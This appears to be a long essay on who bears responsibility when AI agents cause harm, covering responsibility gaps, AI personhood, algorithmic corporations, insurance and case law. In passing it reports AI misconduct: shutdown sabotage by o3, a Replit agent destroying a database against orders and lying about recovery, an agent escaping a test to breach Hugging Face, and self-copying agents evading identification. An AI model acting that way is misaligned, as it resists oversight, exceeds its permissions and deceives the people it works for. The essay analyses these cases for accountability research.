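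So if the hospital gave the agent access to its purchasing system without testing the agent, or without a separate check on equipment that keeps patients alive, whoever decided this is at fault and not just unlucky. How much blame they deserve is less clear. A manager who wrote a vague instruction has done less wrong than a buyer who knowingly orders dangerous pumps, even if the patient's injury is the same. Danaher expects it to be common for many people to each deserve a little blame for a harm much worse than what any of them did.

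In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons. A hospital could similarly divide the blame among the manager who wrote the instruction, the technician who set no spending limit, and the directors who never asked what the agent was allowed to buy. These small shares of blame may not add up to enough to satisfy the patient.

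The reply fails if the hospital was careful. Suppose it had tested the agent on 2,000 past purchases and found that the agent made half as many unsafe choices as the human buyers. Using the agent would then have been the right decision, and the patient would be one of the few people it harmed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's argument that such cases are no worse than a bridge collapsing although everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept these cases if the technology reduces the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and failures are as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. Better standards would make it easier to tell whether the hospital had been careless or the patient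 unlucky.

### Agents that work for weeks

This is harder to judge when an agent runs for a long time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, warns that a small early mistake can grow into a serious failure much later, when it is difficult to trace. Agents can also drift into unsafe behaviour. Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly files infusion pumps under "general supplies" in its first week. In the third week it moves general supplies to a list of vendors that need fewer checks, and in the sixth it signs the contract. A manager who saw only one of these steps would not have been alarmed. According to the survey, the usual measures of success don't help much either, because an agent can take unnecessary risks and still complete the task.

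But the hospital also has those six weeks to check what the agent is doing. The longer an agent runs, the weaker the excuse that events moved too fast for anyone to step in.

Humans also bore some responsibility for a much worse incident in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills, an agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. As DeBardeleben points out, no human directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. People could foresee that an agent might escape during a hacking test without predicting any of its specific actions.

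Blame is harder to assign when an agent outlasts the people who started it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions agents that keep working after their owner's death, and others whose controllers hide behind shell companies. A hidden controller is still to blame, but is hard to find. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this sort of problem to stepping in chewing gum left by someone long gone. The owner's death comes closer to leaving no one to blame. The owner may have been careless not to arrange for the agent to stop, but if the agent first does harm twenty years later, in a way nobody could have imagined, that carelessness explains very little of the harm.

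### Agents that work in groups

When several agents produce a result together, it may be hard to say whose choice it was. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls this a problem of many hands, a term for harms that many people contribute to, which makes each person's share of the responsibility unclear.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, nobody can divide up responsibility properly. They require any division to meet four conditions:

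1. Only those who contributed to causing an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability to predict the outcome allows.
3. For every kind of outcome, at least one member bears a substantial share.
4. The shares add up to the whole.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The proof covers groups containing a loop in which humans and AI agents influence one another. In a loop of n members, no division meets all four conditions once every agent's autonomy is above

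1 − 1/n

which is 0.5 for two members and 0.8 for five. A rough version of the reasoning shows where this comes from. Suppose that at an autonomy of 0.9, each member of a loop of five can predict only a tenth of what determines the outcome. Each can then bear at most a tenth of the responsibility, so together they bear half. The other half belongs to nobody, which breaks the fourth condition.

The theorem depends mostly on its fourth condition, and there is good reason to reject it. If an outcome is partly bad luck, the shares of responsibility should add up to less than the whole. Blame also doesn't have to be divided. Two burglars who carry off a safe that neither could lift alone are each fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts can already hold several defendants liable together for a harm that can't be divided. Their theorem is therefore a good argument against assigning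 individual percentages of blame, but a weaker argument that nobody is to blame. They checked it on 3,000 simulated groups, not on real organisations.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's own example shows what the formula can miss. In a hospital, AI agents move ventilators between patients, overriding the doctors' rules about who gets one first, and a patient dies. They write that the doctor didn't make the decision and the developer couldn't have foreseen it. But somebody set up the agents so that they could override the doctors, and the patient's family would be right to start with that person when asking who is responsible.

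### Gaps that people leave without machines

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame in such cases but deny that AI is the reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies left gaps in blame long before machine learning. A version of the hospital board described earlier could adopt an aim that every director had opposed, because a majority accepted each of the reasons for it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups that decide in roughly this way. If the group's procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, and never splits responsibility so that different members answer for different parts, one member must be deciding alone.

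Some disasters in organisations leave no such gap. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had slept while the doors stood open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* observes that several people were to blame, and that the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved. Many failures of AI agents will probably turn out to be similar once someone has gone through the records.

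We can check whether the software made the difference by imagining a human buyer in its place. If a careful buyer would have chosen the same pumps on the same evidence, nobody would have been to blame in that case either, and the patient was unlucky. But if the manufacturer had published the pumps' failure rates and the agent ignored them, a human buyer who did the same would have been negligent. If the hospital had also tested the agent properly, using it in place of a person has created a real gap in responsibility, because no one bears the blame that the buyer would have borne.

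According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard holds that there is no responsibility gap once we are clear about what responsibility means. The negligent-agent case suggests that there can be one, at least for blame. Such cases may be rare, but if agents replace buyers in thousands of hospitals, patients would take little comfort in knowing that committees used to leave no one to blame either.

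### Four gaps instead of one

Premise 1 concerns blame, and the other forms of responsibility don't all require control and foresight. A minister can explain a decision that an official made without the minister's knowledge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distinguish four gaps, which have different causes:

- In a gap in culpability, no one deserves blame for the harm.
- In a gap in moral accountability, people can't explain to one another what they did. Their example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because they are buried in the software.
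- In a gap in public accountability, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works.
- In a gap in active responsibility, people who build or use a system don't see that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

The hospital could have all four gaps, and could close some without affecting the others. Making someone responsible for the safety of every purchase before it goes through would close the last gap and might have prevented the harm to the patient. If the hospital is public, requiring its software supplier to open its records to a regulator would help with the third. Neither change would make anyone more to blame for the pumps that have already failed.

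A log might help close the gap in moral accountability, but only if it is true. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database after its user had told it not to touch the data, then falsely told him that he couldn't restore it. Medsker and Virmani recommend relying on records that the system makes automatically as the agent acts, because an agent can invent explanations afterwards. Such records would show that the purchasing agent compared two makes of pump and which figures it looked at, but they may not show why it gave the failure rates so little weight.

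*Find the Gap* describes a separate problem that logs would not fix. People harmed by an organisation's software often cannot reach the people there who could answer for what it does. The purchasing manager at the hospital, for example, may never meet a patient. The hospital could change this by sending the manager to the meeting where the patient asks about the pumps.

### Taking responsibility on purpose

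Someone could volunteer to be responsible when no one else is, which would make premise 4 false. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. The hospital's chief executive could promise to take the blame for everything the agent buys.

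Such a promise would make the chief executive think hard before deploying the agent. But people can't come to deserve punishment just by agreeing to it. If the hospital tested the agent thoroughly and the pumps still fail, sacking the chief executive would satisfy the wish for a culprit, but the chief executive would be a scapegoat despite having agreed to take the blame.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener suggested a more modest version in 2022. On his view, someone can take responsibility by saying so, much as they can give permission, and can do it even after the harm has happened. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Kiener means answerability, so the chief executive can tell the patient, "I will answer for this," without pretending to be guilty.

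This would give the patient an explanation and some recognition that the hospital owed them better. But it depends on someone volunteering to answer, and a chief executive worried about lawsuits may prefer to say nothing. A hospital could avoid this problem by making it part of the chief executive's job to answer for the agent's purchases. The patient would then not have to rely on anyone's goodwill.

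### Gaps that might be welcome

The claim that a gap is always bad is also doubtful. Blame can make mistakes harder to correct, because people who fear punishment hide them. Aviation has confidential reporting schemes for this reason. Danaher's 2016 paper adds that harms without culprits might draw attention to the view that courts should focus less on punishment and more on preventing harm.

In 2022 Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone. If two patients need the last ventilator, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and the family of the patient who dies may never forgive them. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare a person that burden.

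The family might not see this as a benefit. Like the grieving relatives in Sparrow's argument, they may want to know that someone felt how much was at stake in the choice. A hospital could respect this by having people set the rule for allocating ventilators, explain it to families and answer their questions, while a machine applies it. No doctor would then have to choose between two patients at the bedside.

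None of this helps much with the pumps, because the hospital did not face a tragic choice. It could have kept the more reliable make and wronged nobody by spending another £60,000 over three years.

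## Whether an AI system could itself be held responsible

The argument that sometimes no one is to blame for what an AI agent does assumes that the agent isn't to blame either. Sparrow defended this assumption by arguing that a machine can't suffer, so it can't be punished. But people want more than punishment when they hold someone responsible. The injured patient also hoped for an explanation, compensation, more careful buying in future, a correction and some recognition of the wrong. The purchasing agent might provide some of these itself.

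### What the agent could do for the patient

The agent can give reasons for choosing the pumps, but they may not be the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to the next question, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. People do something similar. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right most often, and nobody gave its position as the reason.

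Models can sometimes explain their decisions more accurately. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give particular weights to the features of flats, loans and holidays. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, unlike the medical models described earlier, whose reported weightings matched few of their decisions. For now, the patient would be wise to check the agent's explanation against the hospital's records. The same is true of an explanation from a manager who fears a lawsuit.

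The agent would have to own property to pay compensation. It can't own any at present because no AI system is a legal person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirmed in November. A legislature could change that, but the money would still have to come from whoever set the agent up or from the agent's earnings.

An AI agent is easier to correct than a hospital. If retraining works, every copy of the agent stops buying the pumps on the same day, whereas a hospital has to persuade its buyers one at a time. But correcting something doesn't mean holding it responsible, since engineers also correct a lift that stops between floors and nobody thinks the lift is to blame. The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished in 1962 between treating someone as a person to argue with and resent, and treating them as something to manage, cure or train. Retraining is the second kind of treatment. The case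 would be less clear if an agent read the patient's complaint and changed what it bought because of the complaint's content.

Deterrence may not require feelings. According to *How to Count AIs*, an agent that pursues a goal will change its behaviour when something makes the goal harder to reach, as a fine does. The hospital's agent saved £60,000 by choosing the cheaper pumps. If regulators catch one such purchase in ten, an agent that aims only to cut costs will still buy the cheaper pumps unless the fine exceeds £600,000. A human buyer might refuse even if the fine were much smaller, out of shame or concern for patients.

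This calculation assumes that the agent counts a fine as one of the costs it is supposed to cut. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work better when good work would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. So a penalty may influence an agent only when it affects the agent's task, which people usually set. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, gives three conditions for money to influence an agent: the agent must last as one identifiable thing, care a lot about money, and face courts that could actually take its assets. The hospital can copy, rename or delete its purchasing agent, so that agent fails at least the first condition.

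The agent would struggle most with acknowledging the wrong. A person who apologises risks the other person's anger and gives up the chance to deny what happened. The agent could write a better apology than the chief executive could, but it could send one to ten thousand patients in the same minute and lose nothing.

### Something to lose

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that people who break rules risk their reputation, freedom and quality of life, but that it makes no sense to put a machine in jail. Sifakis concludes that responsibility for the harm an AI system does must fall on the developers and organisations that design, deploy and operate it.

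The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant gave a deeper version of this argument in 2024. On the view of responsibility they favour, we hold one another responsible partly because it makes us better at responding to other people's reasons, and it does so because people are vulnerable to one another. A buyer who has to face the injured patient will probably remember it at the next purchase. An AI purchasing agent can harm the patient without being vulnerable to the patient in return. Vallor and Vierkant don't think the trouble with AI is mainly that people can't control or foresee what it does, since psychology suggests that people often lack control over, and insight into, their own actions too.

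Courts fine companies and the public blames them, even though a company has, in the words of an old complaint, "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Christian List argued in 2021 that AI systems resemble organisations because both can be agents without being human. On List's account, an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. None of these conditions requires feelings, and an AI system could in principle meet all three.

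This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a defendant must have feelings, but it doesn't show that accountability would work if nobody involved had them. Fines deter companies because directors want to keep their jobs and shareholders dislike losing money, and when a company apologises, a person has to deliver the apology. A company run entirely by software might still avoid fines, as a manager with no conscience would, because fines get in the way of its goals. But the patient who wants someone to recognise the wrong hopes to affect whoever is listening, and it's hard to see whom the patient could affect if no people were involved.

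Some models already behave as if they had something to lose. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. These results don't show that shutdown would matter to a model the way prison matters to a person, but they do suggest a drawback of giving agents something to lose. An agent that avoids shutdown might hide a bad purchase, much as a human buyer who fears dismissal may.

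### Personhood in pieces

A court might find it useful to have a machine as a defendant, whether or not the machine could deserve blame. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and colleagues propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. Property already works this way, since a tenant farmer can graze a field but not sell it. Similarly, an AI system might be subject to penalties without having the right to vote, or be able to make contracts without anyone having decided that it is conscious.

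Two of their examples show how different the bundles can be. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship in harbour and hear a claim against the ship itself, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. The ship's legal status mostly makes it liable for harm. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle by the local Māori people, who regard it as an ancestor, and its status mostly gives people duties towards it.

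Leibo and colleagues propose the ship as a model for an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent did harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would therefore need what they call an "address", a stable name by which people can find it and impose consequences on it.

A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, but this would work less well against an AI agent. The agent could copy itself elsewhere before the court seized it, and if it runs on software that anyone can download, seizing the software would raise no money for the patient. A court would need to reach the agent's money and computing power.

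Leibo and colleagues also hold that no fact about an AI system settles whether it is a person, morally or legally, and that communities decide this according to what is useful. This is plausible for legal status, but as an account of moral status it has an ugly precedent. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that some arguments for AI personality rely on the law of slavery. Roman masters could let a slave trade with a separate fund, and were usually liable for the slave's debts only up to the fund's value. The arrangement was useful to masters and to the people who dealt with their slaves, but that did not settle what anyone owed the slave.

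### Which AI did it?

A court that wanted to penalise an AI agent would first have to find it. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the user because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to sending the copy that approved the route.

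When an AI agent causes harm, a user or court faces two problems. The first, *thin identity*, is tying the act to a human who could answer for it, which resembles a bank's duty to know its customers. The second, *thick identity*, is telling AI agents apart so that a penalty falls on the one that did the harm.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib explain thick identity with a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If both are content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and give Betty her savings before a court can take them. A court should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

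With AI, it is hard to know which case applies. Copies of an agent may share a goal, or each may pursue its own. A group may include models from several developers, and some members may run for only seconds. An agent that runs for years may get new instructions, memories and a new underlying model, until nothing of the original is left. No one can yet read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers inside it.

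Thick identity is worth this trouble only if penalising agents adds something to penalising their owners. Arbel and colleagues compare penalising only owners to a legal system in which a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and only Walmart can be punished. The employee knew the plan and could have prevented the killings by not committing them, whereas Walmart couldn't watch everyone all the time. The comparison has some force, but Walmart could control software in ways it can't control employees, by recording everything it does, limiting it to a list of permitted actions, or deleting it. The case for penalising agents directly is strongest where these controls fail, or where an agent has so much freedom that its owner can't specify the limits in advance.

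### A company run by software

Their solution to both problems is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It would work roughly like this:

1. Someone registers an A-corp and discloses who owns it. A public registry records any change of ownership.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, which lets it spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts in its name.
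3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions, much as the hospital's purchasing agent did through its chain of credentials.
4. Anyone dealing with one of these agents checks its permission against the registry, which takes milliseconds.
5. Whatever an agent does with a valid permission is the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't escape by arguing that one of its agents went too far.
6. If the A-corp does harm, the victim can sue it and collect from its assets.

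The ownership records provide thin identity. Thick identity would emerge because AI agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and agents inside an A-corp share both. Suppose one agent wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it would be foolish to share it, because the Copenhagen agent could spend the A-corp's money on its own flight. It might still let the Copenhagen agent compare taxi prices. Managers would therefore give real power only to agents that share their goals. Managers who misjudged this would run out of money, so the surviving A-corps would mostly behave like single agents with consistent goals.

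This second mechanism has a drawback that Arbel and colleagues don't dwell on. A badly organised A-corp disappears when it goes bankrupt, and the harm it does can bankrupt it. The people it injured last may then get nothing. Requiring a minimum level of capital would help, but it would make A-corps less attractive to set up.

They don't expect everyone to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A careful supplier could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its registration. They propose eventually requiring registration for agents that act in public, and requiring businesses to check the credentials of the agents they deal with.

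They answer three objections. The first is that the scheme attributes wants and fears to software. They reply that it depends only on how the software behaves, since an agent that acts as if it were pursuing a goal will respond to whatever obstructs that goal. This answers the objection about feelings, but penalties can steer an agent only if its behaviour is consistent enough. Ajayi and colleagues' findings about models' incoherent preferences make it doubtful that current systems meet this condition.

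The second objection is that a dangerous AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop behaving well, and that A-corps would help it gain that power by letting it own things. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would look for resources anyway, and that with A-corps it would be more likely to gather them where courts can see and seize them. It would also have more to gain from obeying the law, and other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it. These are reasons for an AI to wait longer before turning dangerous, but an AI that expected to win would have no reason to fear confiscation. The third objection is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy, and Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax and limit them.

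### Other ways to house an agent

A-corps would need new legislation, but existing US law may already allow an algorithm to direct a limited liability company (LLC) that has no members. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued this in a 2016 article, which *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises. Unlike a corporation, an LLC needs no board of directors. Its founder can write an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever the algorithm determines, and then leave the company without members. A model statute on LLCs would normally dissolve a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern thinks the agreement can override this. A court might disagree, since the statute's drafters probably didn't have companies without people in mind.

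Bayern's company could own property and pay damages, but a victim might find no human behind it. In 2018 another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because criminals would find them especially useful. An A-corp is meant to avoid this by having an owner whom investigators can identify.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering agents in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a new kind of legal object, with protections such as limited liability to encourage people to register. For full registration, someone must post a surety bond, which guarantees payment of claims up to a fixed sum, and adopt a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read. Werbach hopes that these benefits, together with demand from insurers, will make it unnecessary to require registration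 by law. That may be enough for respectable businesses, but people with something to hide would have the least reason to register.

Under a Delaware proposal described in PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, an AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company" in place of a human. The company would have one human or organisational member, who must keep it adequately capitalised. That member would lose limited liability by underfunding the company or using it for fraud. These companies could operate only in a supervised trial scheme. An op-ed in Fortune (2026) argued that a legal form would give courts "a defined target" for responsibility and damages.

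Argentina went furthest, but then drew back. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run entirely by AI. Ybarra's (2026) *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* reports that in June the minister behind the bill told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. The bill made each company liable for harms caused by its agents and required the word "Automatizada" in its name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a short version of the A-corp argument, said this would label the companies without restraining them. The bill included neither a registry nor a duty to disclose owners, so a victim might not find out which company to sue.

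The governing party changed course in August. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that its leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, now wanted every automated company to have someone answerable for it. Ten days later, *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026) reported that the government was still negotiating over the bill to win votes. Bullrich spoke of "physical, human" control, but under the change that iProfesional described, the responsible person could be an individual or another company. Delaware's proposal would likewise accept an organisation as the sole member, so neither rule on its own guarantees that a victim who follows the chain of companies will reach a human.

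### Personhood as a shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main case against AI personhood in 2017. They accepted that the law could make an AI system a person, but thought this morally unnecessary and likely to cause trouble. One danger they saw was that people would use the artificial person as a shield, so that victims could sue it but not the humans who profited from it.

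Suppose a delivery firm's robot injures a pedestrian, and a court awards £500,000. If the firm runs the robot itself, it has to pay the whole sum. If it has moved its robots into a separate AI-run company with £100,000 in the bank, the pedestrian may get only £100,000 and bear the other £400,000, while the firm keeps any profits it has already taken out.

A separate legal person can shield its members from its debts even when no software is involved. The International Tin Council, a body that governments set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. It was a legal person separate from its members, and in 1989 Britain's highest court held that its creditors couldn't recover the debts from the member states.

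Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps but expect courts to stop the worst abuses. Judges can already make owners pay personally if they underfund a company, mix its money with their own or use it for fraud. Anyone who orders a wrong or negligently builds a harmful system also stays liable for it. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented deters nobody. But they overlook that a firm facing liability for every injury, preventable or not, has a reason to run fewer robots if the injuries cost more than the robots earn.

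*Operational Agency* (2026) recommends that courts use evidence about how a machine worked to trace an outcome back to the people whose choices it carried out, instead of treating the machine as a person. This avoids shielding those people from liability, but it helps only when there is someone to trace, and there may be nobody if an agent is still running after its owner is gone.

Some US states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho enacted a law against it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah enacted a ban in 2024 that also covers plants and the weather. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested giving robots the status of "electronic persons", but the EU has since dropped the idea, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports.

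The state laws may have less effect than they appear to, because a state can deny that any AI is a legal person and still let an AI run a company that is one. An A-corp would be a corporation, which is already a legal person, and the AI systems inside it would have no legal status of their own. The same is true of Bayern's LLC. Only a law like the Ohio bill, which restricts what jobs an AI can do, would clearly prevent an AI from running such a company.

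### Whether insurance could take the place of a responsible person

If the patient mainly needs money, an insurer may help more than the agent or the manager. Insurance can also encourage care, because an insurer can charge more for a badly tested agent or refuse to cover it.

The insurance industry has developed both exclusions for AI risks and policies that cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which would rule out almost any claim connected with AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover for failures of AI tools, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year, planning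 to audit AI agents against a safety standard and insure them.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers may rely on the same model. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a £100,000 loss in a year. The average loss is £1,000 per hospital, so the insurer needs at least £10 million in premiums. If the hospitals' agents fail independently, claims will usually total between £8 million and £12 million. If a single flaw would make them all fail together, the average loss is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying £1 billion. It would need access to far more capital, and its customers would have to pay for that.

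Insurers also know little about how often agents fail. Werbach expects a registry to help by supplying the information an insurance market needs. If agents had lasting identifiers, an insurer could at least tell whether an agent it is asked to cover is the same one that caused three claims last year.

But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if nobody is liable for the pumps, the insurer pays nothing. A scheme could instead compensate anyone an agent harms, whether or not someone is liable. New Zealand has done something similar for accidents in general since 1974. Its public scheme covers injuries from medical treatment, including those from failed equipment, regardless of fault, and in return injured people generally can't sue for compensation. They can still complain to an independent health commissioner, who can investigate the hospital and recommend an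 apology. A patient there could be compensated without blaming anyone, and then ask the commissioner to find out who had let software choose the pump.

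## Whom the law holds to account now

Few countries have a scheme like New Zealand's, so in most places an injured patient who wants compensation has to find somebody who owes it. The law usually holds an organisation liable, occasionally an individual, and never the AI agent, which can't own or owe anything. Most disputes are therefore about which organisation should pay and how much the patient has to prove.

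### From a harm to a defendant

A patient can sue for negligence if someone who owed them a duty of care failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test of what is reasonable. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a separate check on life-support equipment would cost the hospital £5,000 a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of a £100,000 injury. The expected harm is £10,000 a year, more than the check costs, so leaving it out is careless. If the check cost £20,000 a year, leaving it out would pass the test, and an injured patient would get nothing for negligence. Courts rarely do this sum, but they weigh much the same things.

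Under British product liability law, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. This is probably the patient's easiest claim, because the pump failed, and the fact that software chose it doesn't affect the claim.

Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer must also pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it trained and supervised them well.

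| Route | What the patient must show | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone's carelessness caused the injury | The manager who gave the instruction, the hospital, or the agent's developer |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the injury | The pump's maker, or the agent's developer if the software counts as a defective product |
| Vicarious liability | A member of staff committed a wrong at work | The hospital |

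Vicarious liability works badly when software replaces staff. A human buyer who ignored the pumps' published failure rates would be negligent, and the hospital would have to pay. Software can't be negligent, because only a legal person can owe a duty of care. If the agent ignored the same figures, the patient would have to show that a person was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. So a hospital that had done all three carefully might have to pay for a buyer's mistake but not for the same mistake by its agent.

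This legal gap matches the gap in blame that arises when a well-tested agent does something that would have been negligent in a person. Courts could close it by making the hospital pay whenever the purchase would have been careless if a human had made it. That would be fair to patients, since the hospital chose to replace its human buyer and keeps the savings. But the hospital would have to pay even when none of its staff were at fault, and judges may prefer to leave such a change to legislators.

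Contracts affect who finally pays. Suppose the hospital pays the developer £20,000 a year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the hospital has to pay the patient £500,000 because of a flaw in the software, it can recover only £20,000 from the developer. The patient never signed that contract, so can still sue the developer directly, but would have to prove that the developer was careless or the software defective.

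### Blaming the machine in court

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants from answering such claims by arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill's definition of AI covers software that only makes recommendations as well as agents that act.

Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, though the original bill did not say so explicitly. Two business groups worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version. The final text protects the kinds of evidence the groups listed. Patients still have to prove their whole case, and one of the bill's supporters pointed out that it would not make this easier.

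The permitted arguments can come close to the forbidden one. If the hospital were in California, it could not argue that the agent caused the injury on its own, but it could argue that it had tested the agent on 2,000 purchases and could not have foreseen that the agent would ignore the failure rates. Both arguments rely on the agent's independence, but the first shifts responsibility from the hospital to the agent, while the second defends the hospital's own conduct. If the second succeeds, the patient may get nothing from the hospital, just as before the law changed.

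The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won by blaming an autonomous AI. It cited *Moffatt v Air Canada* as an example of a defendant trying. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was planning to fly to a grandmother's funeral, that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. But the airline accepted such requests only before the flight, and it refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, because a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

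Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. That argument would have failed for a human employee too. The tribunal said it amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and the case is famous because people attribute those words to the airline. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the case shows how a sensible adjudicator reacted but does little to settle the law.

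The regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result in 2024. A business information website had wrongly announced that a company was about to be removed from the commercial register for lack of assets, because software had matched an official notice to the wrong company. The operator argued that the process was automatic. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish information this way.

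Other legislatures are following California. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### The employer or the software company

An employer that can't blame its software might still blame the company that sold it. *Mobley v Workday* is the main American test of whether such a company is liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

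Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead in 2024, on the theory that Workday (the company, not its software) may have been the employers' agent. If employers hand part of the job of rejecting applicants to another business, discrimination law can apply to that business as well. Lin reasoned that the law would be much weaker if it treated decisions by software differently from decisions by people.

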